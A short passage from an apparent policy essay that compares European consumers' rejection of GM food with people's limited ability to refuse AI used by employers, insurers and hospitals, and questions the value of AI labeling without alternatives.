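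European shoppers could also easily refuse GM food, because an ordinary can of tomatoes was just as good. People can cancel a chatbot subscription, but many would lose something useful. They often can't refuse the AI that an employer uses to sort applications or an insurer uses to set prices, and they may not know it is being used. Labeling that AI would help them only if they had an alternative.

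The closest equivalents to the supermarkets are large buyers of AI such as hospitals, schools and employers. A hospital group could promise patients that no AI will read their scans, and competitors might copy it if enough patients cared. But the group would give up any savings or better diagnoses the AI offered, while British supermarkets lost very little by changing their soy.
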